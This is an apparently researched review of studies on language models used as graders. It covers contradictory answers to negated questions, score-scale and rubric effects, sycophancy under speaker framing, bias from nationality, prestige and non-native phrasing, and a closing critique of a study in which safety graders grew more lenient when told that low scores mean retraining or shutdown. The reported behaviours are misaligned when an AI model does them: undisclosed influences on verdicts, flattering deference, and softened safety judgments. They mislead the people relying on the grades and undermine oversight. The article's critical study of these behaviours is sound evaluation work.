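All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were mixed. Most of these biases look small because they are averaged over all items, including the great majority on which the grader was consistent. GPT-5's bias of −1.38 corresponds to about four double noes for every double yes. Llama 3.2 1B has almost no agreement bias only because its many double yeses and double noes cancel out.

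Random variation between runs explains little of this inconsistency in GPT-5-mini, the only model for which Hwang and colleagues measured that variation. Its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items across three runs of identical prompts, compared with 5.69% between the opposite questions.

### Does the grader understand the question?

One objection is that these pairs test reading more than grading. Language models have long had trouble with negation, and a grader that overlooks the "non-" in "non-toxic" will contradict itself even if it can recognise toxicity well.

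For the smallest models, the objection is probably right. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer to both grammar questions 91.55% of the time, far more often than it would by chance, and Qwen 2.5 3B mostly answered no. Neither result is much evidence of how these models judge grammar or truth, and the 66.29% at the top of the range is better read as a reason not to use a model this small as a grader.

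Inconsistency falls steeply with model size, from 66.29% to 7.89% in the Llama family, as the objection predicts, but then it levels off. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini, and both remained well above the 0.8% that noise would produce. GPT-5 evidently handles the word "non-toxic", since it contradicted itself on only 2.1% of the toxicity items. It was mainly inconsistent on jailbreaks, where the grader has to decide how much detail makes guidance "concrete". The results for Qwen 2.5 14B are harder to explain. It contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs but only 4.3% of the grammar pairs, so it had no general difficulty with negative questions, and the smaller 7B model contradicted itself on only 5.7% of the same toxicity pairs.

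The jailbreak questions are also not exact opposites. A reply that names a tactic without explaining it might neither provide concrete guidance nor quite avoid it, so answering no to both questions would be reasonable. This doesn't explain GPT-5's answers in the charity example, which described the same content as vague in one and specific in the other, but it may explain some of the other 31 cases. An experiment with strict negations, and with human ratings of how borderline each item is, could distinguish inconsistent grading from borderline replies.

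The right fix depends on the cause. If the grader misreads negation, the operator can just ask the question positively. If the problem is an undefined threshold, asking positively only hides it, and the operator needs to define what counts as concrete. Asking both questions doubles the number of grading calls, but it identifies the items on which the grader's answers conflict, so a person can review them.

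### Scales, labels and rubric order

Changing the scale is another way to reword a request for a score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical ranges, some ordinary (0 to 5, 0 to 100) and some very odd (0.74 to 1.48). They converted every score *s* to a common scale:

converted score = 100 × (*s* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

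On average over the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 range. Some of these differences would probably appear even if the same prompt were repeated. The share was higher for tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing or chatbot replies (19.9%), than for tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

The scores seem to shift because GPT-5-mini gives round numbers in place of full marks. In a further test with a range of 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points compared with the 0-to-100 range. The most common score, 7.0, made up 58.5% of the total and converts to only 80. On the 0-to-5 range, the most common score was 5, which converts to 100. A range of 1.3 to 2.04 changed scores much less because the round number nearest the top, 2.0, converts to 95.

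Scores also differ between commonly used ranges, not just unusual ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, the average for the same answers fell from 97.4 on the 0-to-5 range to 93.3 on the 0-to-10 range. A developer who compared a new model's score on the 0-to-10 range with an old model's score on the 0-to-5 range could mistake this difference for a real decline.

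Changing the score range may sometimes change the meaning of the question. A score of 0 seems neutral on a scale from −5 to 5 but is the worst possible score on a scale from 0 to 5. When Kim and colleagues told the grader to award the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of large differences on the 6.2-to-7.2 range fell from 64.8% to 3.2% for mathematics problems. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is much less definite than "fully correct".

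Kim and colleagues also compared 17 graders on science and mathematics questions, changing the scoring range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48. More than 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's scores moved by over 10 points, against 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Larger models were usually steadier, although Qwen3-8B (15.7%) was steadier than Qwen3-32B (21.0%).

When a rubric describes each level in words, the numbers are only names for the levels, so changing them should not affect the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five graders and a five-level rubric. They replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, or kept the numbers and listed the levels from best to worst or in random order. GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores, depending on the change and the dataset. Qwen3-8B changed the most scores, up to 46%, when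 the best level was listed first. Most changes were by one point. The study used temperature 0 to keep scores the same across repeated runs, which doesn't always work, so these percentages include some changes that would have occurred even with an identical prompt.

The usual format was not always the most accurate. On one dataset, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.567 when the levels ran from 1 to 5, 0.584 when they ran from 5 to 1 and 0.595 when they were in random order. These differences are small, and random order made most of the other graders less accurate. Still, a flip rate only measures how often grades differ from those given under the experimenter's starting prompt, which may not be the most accurate one.

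### Evaluation and formatting inside the model

GPT-5-mini's tendency to give scores of 7.0 suggests that a grader may reach a stable assessment and then distort it when turning it into a number. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation between assessing and scoring inside five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect) from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The conflict is mild because 3 is the middle of the scale, but the answers are an odd pair for two descriptions that match.

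Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components affected the models' answers when they gave a rating and when they chose a category such as yes or no. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, mattered in both cases. The researchers call these the Latent Evaluator. Others, mostly near the end of the model, mattered for only one format and are called Task Formatters. Disabling the shared components destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it generally did less damage to factual knowledge than disabling an equal number of random components, which suggests that the shared components are fairly specialised.

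They then tried moving a judgment from one format to the other. They recorded the activity of the shared components while a model rated an item 5 out of 5, then inserted it while the same model answered a yes-or-no question to which it would normally say no. If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should change to yes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it did at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks and 66% of the time on the fifth, which used restaurant and shop reviews.

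The other models mostly did not switch. Gemma 3 27B switched in 96.8% of sentence-similarity pairs but in about 5% or fewer on every other task, and Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 25%. Feldhus and colleagues think this is because the formatting stage does not accept the transplanted signal. They concede that the signal itself might depend on the format, in which case judgment and formatting would not separate cleanly. Their explanation is supported by the finding that pushing the shared components along a single direction shifted the models' ratings in cases where transplanting the whole pattern failed. The evidence for a stable judgment with a fragile final step is therefore strong in one small model and suggestive in the rest. None of it comes from the large commercial models that many operators use.

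If the account is right, agreement between formats understates how good the underlying evaluation is, and researchers could read the judgment from the model's internal activity instead. That worked best on small sets of preference data. For star ratings of reviews, averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities was more accurate, and it needs no access to the model's internal activity.

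### From "is this statement correct?" to "is this speaker correct?"

*From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) compared two ways of asking a language model to grade the same answer. It used 790 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. In one version, the grader judged whether a statement of the form "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]" was correct. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the grader judged whether Speaker 2 was correct.

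| Grader | Correct answers accepted (%), statement → speaker | Incorrect answers rejected (%), statement → speaker | Answers accepted overall (%), statement → speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 → 75.1 | 80.3 → 67.3 | 40 → 54 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 → 75.4 | 90.4 → 78.5 | 33 → 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 → 84.4 | 75.9 → 64.4 | 49 → 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 79.7 → 77.8 | 28 → 30 |
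| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 → 25.7 | 83.5 → 85.5 | 24 → 20 |

The average performance change of 9.24 percentage points is the mean size of the ten changes in the first two columns, regardless of direction. Overall accuracy changed less, by at most 3.5 points, because the graders that accepted more correct answers also accepted more incorrect ones.

Rabbani and colleagues describe the first three graders as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with a person. The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests that this description may not fit Mistral Small 3. Exactly half of the answers were correct, so an ideal grader would accept 50%. Mistral Small 3 accepted only 33% when asked about the statement and 48% when asked about the speaker, and its accuracy rose, so the statement question seems to be the one that distorted its grading. The description fits Gemma 3 12B much better, since its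 acceptance rate went from 49% to 60%.

The follow-up, *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to nine question sets and to real disputes from Reddit. Its score adds the rise in accepted correct answers to the rise in accepted incorrect ones, so +30 means that the grader accepts an answer about 15 points more often when it is attributed to a speaker than when it is presented as a statement. GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on the Reddit disputes. These opposite shifts cancelled out in its overall score of −1.1, which on its own would suggest that framing had almost no effect.

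These are failures of invariance only if the two questions are equivalent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. "The correct answer is X" implies that X is the only right answer, or at least the best one, whereas a speaker who says X can be correct even if there is more to say. *From Fact to Judgment* includes "Sugar may make children hyper" among its incorrect answers. This is plainly wrong as the single correct answer to how sugar affects children, but easier to let pass, though still misleading, as a cautious remark in conversation. People also tend to judge speakers partly on whether they were being reasonable, especially when the subject is advice or a quarrel.

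Some of the graders' explanations suggest that they switched standards. For the claim that there are secret bunkers under Denver Airport, a grader required confirmed evidence when judging the statement but excused the speaker because such theories exist. That goes beyond charitable reading, since the existence of a theory doesn't make it true. TruthfulQA asks about facts, where the two questions are close enough that a shift of 10 or 15 points is worrying. The Reddit result is much weaker evidence of error, because those disputes have no answer key. The researchers asked graders about the other party to each dispute and assumed that the right answer was the opposite of the forum's most popular verdict on the poster. That assumption fails in quarrels where both people overreact or neither does.

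A cleaner experiment would keep the sentence the same and add only the speaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) uses this design to study peer pressure on models that answer questions. The prompt contains either "The answer is X." or the same words after "Person 1:". Most of the shift towards the inserted answer occurs even when no speaker is named. Some of the shift in the experiments on graders may likewise come from the sentence rather than the speaker.

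The speaker also seems to matter. In *DialDefer*, GPT-4o mini scored +28.0 on TruthfulQA with the label "Speaker 2". Changing the label to "LLM" without changing the answer lowered the score by 16.2 points, while changing it to "User" raised it by 1.5.

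## Naming the author, nationality or institution

Naming a speaker's nationality or university gives a grader more information than a generic label such as "User", and some of that information may be relevant to the score.

### Agreeing with a statement and agreeing with its author

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested source labels on politically sensitive subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no author. The other nine attributed the statements to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four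 models by name.

With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, where DeepSeek's average agreement was 56% with Grok 2's statements and 92% with its own. Germani and Spitale measure agreement between models as the average rating one model gave another's statements, which doesn't show that two graders would give matching scores to any particular statement.

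In the preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, all four models gave lower ratings to texts attributed to a Chinese author. DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, had the largest drop. Its agreement fell by 6.18% across all topics compared with the blind condition, and by 24.43% on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.22% for Grok 2 and 2.64% for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.51% was not statistically significant. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* gives a figure of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek, which probably describes particular statements, since it is far above these averages.

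Some individual ratings fell to 0% when the author's nationality was given. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors than with unnamed ones, and there was no visible penalty on environmental topics.

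General hostility to Chinese authors would not produce this pattern. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models treat people as likely to share their government's position and mark a statement down when it departs from that position. The label seems to have led the models to grade whether such a person would hold the view rather than whether the view is right.

That is a serious error, but it concerns agreement, not quality. A teacher can disagree with an essay and still give it top marks. The blind ratings were also so high that a label could lower them much more easily than raise them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much naming an author's nationality would change a mark for quality.

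*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) comes closer to that question and uses newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename in the prompt changed. It was either "Document" alone or a document "from" Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model graded each text 152 times under each filename. On average, the texts scored 0.05 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey" with Sonnet and Argon, and no lower with Sol.

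The differences are small on average but larger for individual texts. Argon gave "Chen" 0.35 points less than "Sergey" for an extract from a book, but 0.24 points more for an answer to an exam question. After 152 runs, repeat noise can't explain gaps of that size. Still, four texts are too few to show how these models treat Chinese names in general. Ethnicity may not be the cause of the gaps, since other small changes of wording also move scores.

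Labels that name a model also have mixed effects. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models assess sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The models did not favour their own selections in blind grading. With labels, they raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whichever model had made them. Popov found no such consistency. Sonnet gave the exam answer 0.75 points more under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but the book extract 0.56 points less.

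### The same manuscript from different universities

*Prestige over merit* tested the effect of institutional prestige using ten research articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. The researchers presented each article to GPT-4o mini as the work of a single invented author, combining 40 names, chosen to suggest different genders and ethnicities, with four universities: Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university from each of their states. As editor, the model gave a quality score from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject the paper without review (a desk rejection). As reviewer, it gave another quality score, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection. For each of these five tasks, the model produced 80,000 responses with a named author and 500 without.

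| Outcome | Named author compared with blind | Low prestige compared with high |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | +1.3% | −1.0% |
| Reviewer's quality score | +1.0% | −0.6% |
| Editor rejects without review | −0.03 percentage points | +0.02 percentage points (not significant) |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | −1.7 percentage points | +0.5 percentage points |

The paper's main result is that naming the author cut recommendations to reject by about 25%, which is the drop of 1.7 percentage points divided by the average rejection rate of 6.7%. The evidence is weaker than the 402,500 responses suggest, because the blind rate of 8.2% comes from only 500 reviews. Of these, 41 recommended rejection, compared with the 33 or 34 expected at the average rate, so the whole effect amounts to seven or eight reviews. A rate estimated from 500 reviews has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so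 a gap of 1.7 could plausibly be chance. The paper reports a much smaller standard error, 0.35 points, but it groups responses by author name. The blind reviews have no name and presumably form a single group, in which case the calculation misses most of the uncertainty in the blind rate.

The comparison between universities is more reliable, since it has 40,000 responses for each group. Editors' scores were lower for the less prestigious universities in the physical sciences (−0.5%), biology (−1.1%) and the social sciences (−1.7%), and all three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The effects are small, though, since a 1% penalty on a score of 80 is less than one point. Gender and ethnicity changed quality scores by an average of 0.3% or less. However, the gap between women and men in recommended rejections was 1.6 points less favourable to women at the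 less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Desk rejections made up 10% of the editor's decisions and all fell on the biology papers, as would happen if the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time. An author's name could hardly change such lopsided decisions. The researchers expect prestige to matter more for borderline work.

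Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, used a broader sample of 252 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, which had rejected half of them. Nine models reviewed each paper when it was attributed to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, and all nine favoured the highly ranked group. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini rated the paper higher under the higher-ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, with ties in the rest. The university also affected some decisions. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers to acceptance when they were attributed to a highly ranked university and 17.5% when they were attributed to a lower-ranked one. Longer publication records and senior positions also raised ratings.

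Whole-number ratings hid part of the preference. Ministral 8B's ratings were tied in 94.2% of comparisons for accepted papers. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, the stronger university received the higher rating in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. These percentages show the direction of the preference but not its size, because a difference as small as 0.01 counted as a win.

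The pattern also appears outside machine learning. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn (2025) ran 8,910 evaluations of economics papers with four models, which gave higher ratings to papers attributed to elite institutions and top male authors than to the same papers without names.

Operators can't rely on a grader's explanations to reveal this kind of influence. Some reviews in *Justice in Judgment* stated it openly, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." But *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found that such admissions are rare. Six models chose between two factual explanations or two pieces of creative writing, each followed by a label, and gave a reason. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first explanation by 30 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the date.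 Source labels such as "human" and "LLM" had smaller effects, and no model mentioned them in more than about 2% of its reasons. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in about half of their reasons when choosing between factual explanations, but it still swayed them.

### Cues in the writing itself

Deleting the author's name does not always hide the author. GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers even after the researchers removed the names, so they also had to alter the titles and abstracts. A model is unlikely to recognize the writer of a school essay, but the essay can still reveal facts about them.

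Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of 5,592 American school essays were native speakers of English. In a separate session, the model scored the same essays from 1 to 6. It was right about the writer's language background 82% of the time on average, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate. The best evidence that the model could recognize language background comes from the essays on distance learning, a quarter of which were by non-native speakers. On these the model was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native". The model rarely guessed a writer's gender.

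When GPT-4o identified the language background correctly, its scores were on average 0.21 points further from the human scores for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it did not, the errors for non-native speakers were slightly smaller. This doesn't prove that recognising a non-native speaker causes the model to misjudge the essay, because the essays that are easiest to recognise probably contain the most unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly.

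*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) has a similarly ambiguous result. It tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained to mark essays. The 12,100 essays came from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and human markers had placed each in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish between 0.21 and 0.33 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The model may have been penalising features of East Asian writers' English that are not faults under the rubric. But each band covers a range of scores, and human markers put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'. If German speakers write better English on average, their essays probably sit nearer the top of each band, and even a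 perfect grader would give them higher scores within it.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by rewriting the same answers. They wrote 60 answers in standard academic English, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and rewrote them with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The prompt told the graders not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. Even so, the rewritten essays scored lower by an average of 1.35 points out of 10 when Llama 3.3 70B graded them and 0.90 when Qwen 2.5 72B did. The only other significant loss from non-native phrasing was 0.40 points in mathematics with Qwen.

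Of the three, this is the clearest evidence that the phrasing itself lowers marks. But wording and argument are hard to separate in an essay, so the rewriting may have made some arguments less precise. Independent readers could check for that. The graders mostly ignored the phrasing in mathematics and programming, where a clumsy sentence seldom changes whether the answer is right.

### Affiliation as evidence

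Good universities select their researchers, equip them well and surround them with capable colleagues. Their papers are probably better on average, so a grader that ignores the university appears to be throwing information away. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it can be made exact. Suppose a grader reads a manuscript and forms an impression *r* of its quality, and suppose that manuscripts from the same university have an average quality *m*. If quality and reading errors both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate is

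estimate = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*) · *m*, where *w* = *σ*<sub>quality</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*σ*<sub>quality</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>error</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here *σ*<sub>quality</sub> is the standard deviation of quality among manuscripts from one university, and *σ*<sub>error</sub> is the standard deviation of the grader's error. Suppose the average quality is 7 at one university and 5 at another, and both standard deviations are 1. A manuscript that strikes the grader as a 6 should then get 6.5 if it comes from the first university and 5.5 if it comes from the second. The university should matter less when the grader can judge the work more accurately. If a more careful reading cuts *σ*<sub>error</sub> to 0.25, the estimates become 6.06 and 5.94.

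If the score is for something fully visible on the page, such as the quality of the writing or the validity of a proof, a grader has no good reason to use the author's identity unless it reads badly. In Popov's test, the three models had every word they were asked to judge, so a filename could hardly justify a change of 0.35 points.

*Prestige over merit* argues that prestige carried no information in its audit because the manuscripts were identical. That is true of the experiment, but the model had no information showing that the researchers had assigned the universities at random. A grader that sensibly used affiliation to correct for its own reading errors would also have looked biased in this audit. The result shows that prestige affects the score, but a further argument is needed to show that it shouldn't.

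A grader can't tell from a paper whether the laboratory calibrated its instruments or left out an inconvenient result, so the laboratory's record is relevant if the score is supposed to reflect how likely the findings are to be true. The record is also relevant to a proposal, which depends on work nobody has done yet. There is less reason to consider an author's likely resources when the paper is finished. One review in *Justice in Judgment* noted that the author's affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", but the experiments in the paper already show what the author managed to do with the resources available.

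If models used prestige to fill gaps of this kind, prestige should matter most in biology, where results depend heavily on laboratories and equipment. But in *Prestige over merit*, the largest penalty on editors' scores was in the social sciences. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the study had only three or four papers per field.

A grader's assumptions about universities can also be wrong. The same researchers had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent 8,000 CVs for their fictional authors. It gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. A grader that makes this mistake is using the wrong *m* in the formula, which can make its estimate worse than if it ignored the university. Data or code would be better evidence than the university's name.

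**When the cue is accurate but unfair.** First language predicts TOEFL results, as the difference between German and Japanese speakers shows, but marking down an essay because its author grew up in Japan would be unfair. In the example with two universities, if each supplies half of the manuscripts, using the university reduces the grader's typical error from about 0.8 points to about 0.7. But a manuscript that deserves a 7 now gets an average of 6 if it comes from the weaker university and 7 if it comes from the stronger one. The grader becomes more accurate overall by underrating people who did better than others in their group, and they can't remove that penalty by writing a better manuscript.

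An exam mark or a review is supposed to reflect what the individual did, so the extra accuracy doesn't justify the penalty. Some of the cue's accuracy may also come from earlier grading. Researchers with famous affiliations get better reviews, which help them win grants and posts, and this makes their institutions look stronger. If a hiring committee sees both the score and the university, it may count the university twice.

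The same cue can be relevant in a different way when a decision is about something other than quality. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank, but one came from the Global North and the other from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries.

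| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimated probability if both countries were equally rich |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 0.11–0.13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 0.11–0.13 |

The three large models mostly favoured the person from the poorer country, which is a defensible way to break a tie if the aim is to help whoever has the least access. The two small models favoured the Global North even at equal income, typically citing reasons such as strong academic traditions and networks. When the choice was between academic ranks, GPT-4o picked a PhD candidate in all but one of about 1,567 decisions, while Claude usually picked a tenured professor to receive the CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, whatever the country, which shows that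 a preference can stay hidden until places are scarce. These results don't show how the models would grade these people's work.

### Human evaluators

People don't always respond to an author's identity either. In a field experiment at a large multinational technology company, managers evaluated employees' ideas. Some managers saw the proposer's name, unit and location, and others saw only the idea. The researchers predicted that hiding these details would reduce bias against women and against people from other units and locations, but they detected no such bias. An online experiment gave the same result, and in a third study people overestimated how large such biases are.

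Academic reviewers have responded more strongly to status. *Prestige over merit* cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for those at top-ranked institutions. Popov describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees found a paper more novel, relevant and clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. The managers' results may have differed because a colleague's office location is a much weaker signal than a Nobel prize. The managers' experiment also didn't test fame or institutional rank, the cues that most consistently moved the models' scores. *Prestige over merit* had no human reviewers for its ten manuscripts, so it can't show whether replacing human reviewers with GPT-4o mini would increase or reduce the advantage of a Harvard affiliation.

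## Telling the grader about consequences and the organisation

A university's name may hint at how good a manuscript is, but a note saying that low scores will get a chatbot switched off gives no evidence about the quality of its replies, so a grader should reach the same verdict with or without the note. Gupta and colleagues used notes like this in their main experiment, where graders decided whether a chatbot's reply was safe.

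### Retraining, shutdown and deployment

The researchers collected 1,520 replies and fixed them before grading began. The questions came from three benchmarks: 150 harmful requests from HarmBench, 150 adversarial prompts from WildGuard and the 80 ordinary questions of MT-bench. Each benchmark had equal numbers of good answers, formulaic refusals, overtly harmful texts and borderline answers. The borderline answer about household chemicals, for example, explains which mixtures give off toxic vapour but omits the safety advice.

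Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B graded every reply. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and it writes out its reasoning before answering. Each grader had to give a verdict of safe or unsafe, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason, but the prompt did not define "safe". In the neutral condition, the system prompt only described the model as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three conditions added a two-sentence note that described the evaluation and then one consequence: retraining for low-scoring models, permanent removal for low-scoring models, or wide deployment for high-scoring models. The three graders judged 1,520 replies under each of the four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

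The researchers measured the change in the percentage of replies labelled unsafe. They expected the first two notes to make the graders more lenient and the deployment note to make them stricter. But in the averages they published for HarmBench and WildGuard, all three graders became more lenient under all three notes, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. In the largest drop they highlight, DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench replies unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the deployment note, a difference of about 15 replies out of 150.

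The borderline replies generally moved most on the two safety benchmarks:

| Grader and benchmark | Unsafe, neutral prompt (%) | Retraining (points) | Shutdown (points) | Deployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
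| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

### Recounting the results

The paper's main evidence for a general effect is that 58 of the 72 results on the safety benchmarks were lenient or unchanged. Its detailed tables show 56, with 46 decreases in unsafe verdicts, 10 results with no change and 16 increases. Counting unchanged results as lenient also distorts the significance test, which assumes that if the notes had no effect, a result would be equally likely to count as lenient or not. Some results would be exactly zero, so more than half would be expected to count as lenient even without an effect.

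Without the zeros, 46 of 62 results are still lenient, which is far from an even split. But the results are not independent, because the same replies appear under every note and every grader, and all three notes are compared with the same neutral run. If that run happened to produce a few too many unsafe verdicts, all three notes would look lenient.

The effect is also much weaker on WildGuard than on HarmBench. HarmBench has 30 decreases and three increases, while WildGuard has 16 decreases and 13 increases. The average change was −2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard, and most of the WildGuard decrease came from DeepSeek-V3. Averaging the two benchmarks from the detailed tables gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points, smaller than the published 2.2 to 3.5, although all nine averages are still negative. The three published averages for Qwen match its HarmBench results alone,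 so the calculation may have left out some of the WildGuard data.

The count of 72 excludes MT-bench. Its results split almost evenly, with 13 decreases, 3 zeros and 14 increases, but all nine results for refusals moved towards "unsafe". Even with the neutral prompt, Qwen labelled 77% of these refusals unsafe and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55%, although declining to answer an ordinary question endangers nobody. The graders seem to have used "unsafe", which the prompt did not define, as a label for bad answers. The MT-bench results are therefore poor evidence about safety grading in either direction.

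Chance could explain many of the smaller shifts. DeepSeek-R1-32B ran at temperature 0.6, and the paper does not report a second run of the neutral prompt, so it does not show how much verdicts vary between identical runs. When Yorke reran a grader, about a fifth of outcomes changed, but that grader was comparing pairs of answers, and Yorke cautions that the rate for safety classification needs to be measured separately. If a rerun changed 20% of the verdicts on 150 borderline replies in random directions, the unsafe rate would typically move by about 3.7 points, more than most of DeepSeek-R1-32B's shifts. The drop of 9.8 points is well beyond that, but it is the largest of this grader's 24 results on the safety benchmarks, and the same note moved its verdicts on borderline WildGuard replies 2.4 points the other way.

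DeepSeek-V3 provides better evidence. It ran at temperature 0, and its unsafe rate on borderline replies fell under every note on all three benchmarks, by 2.7 to 12.5 points. Chance could explain this pattern only if three separate neutral runs had all been too strict. The biggest drop, on MT-bench, was ten replies out of 80. The paper reports a *p*-value below 0.001 for this drop from McNemar's test. The usual two-sided version cannot give a value that low for a net change of ten, but even 0.002 would be convincing. Something in the notes probably made this grader more lenient.

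It is less clear that the stated consequences caused the effect. The notes also announced a safety programme or a critical audit, and any official-sounding addition might have had a similar effect. That would explain why the deployment note had an effect in the same direction as the other two. Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. Testing a neutral note of the same length would help to separate these explanations. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Grounded but Not Immune*, where they told graders that an expert had already reviewed the work. A note that named a reviewer but gave no opinion had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, so the effect in their experiment came from the asserted opinion.

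Some of the leniency caused by the notes made the graders more accurate. Of the 46 decreases, 21 were on good answers and refusals, which the graders should have labelled safe anyway. Another 14 were on borderline replies, for which the paper has no human labels. The clearest errors are the 11 decreases on overtly harmful replies. On HarmBench, Qwen missed 4% of these replies with the neutral prompt and 8% with either the shutdown note or the deployment note.

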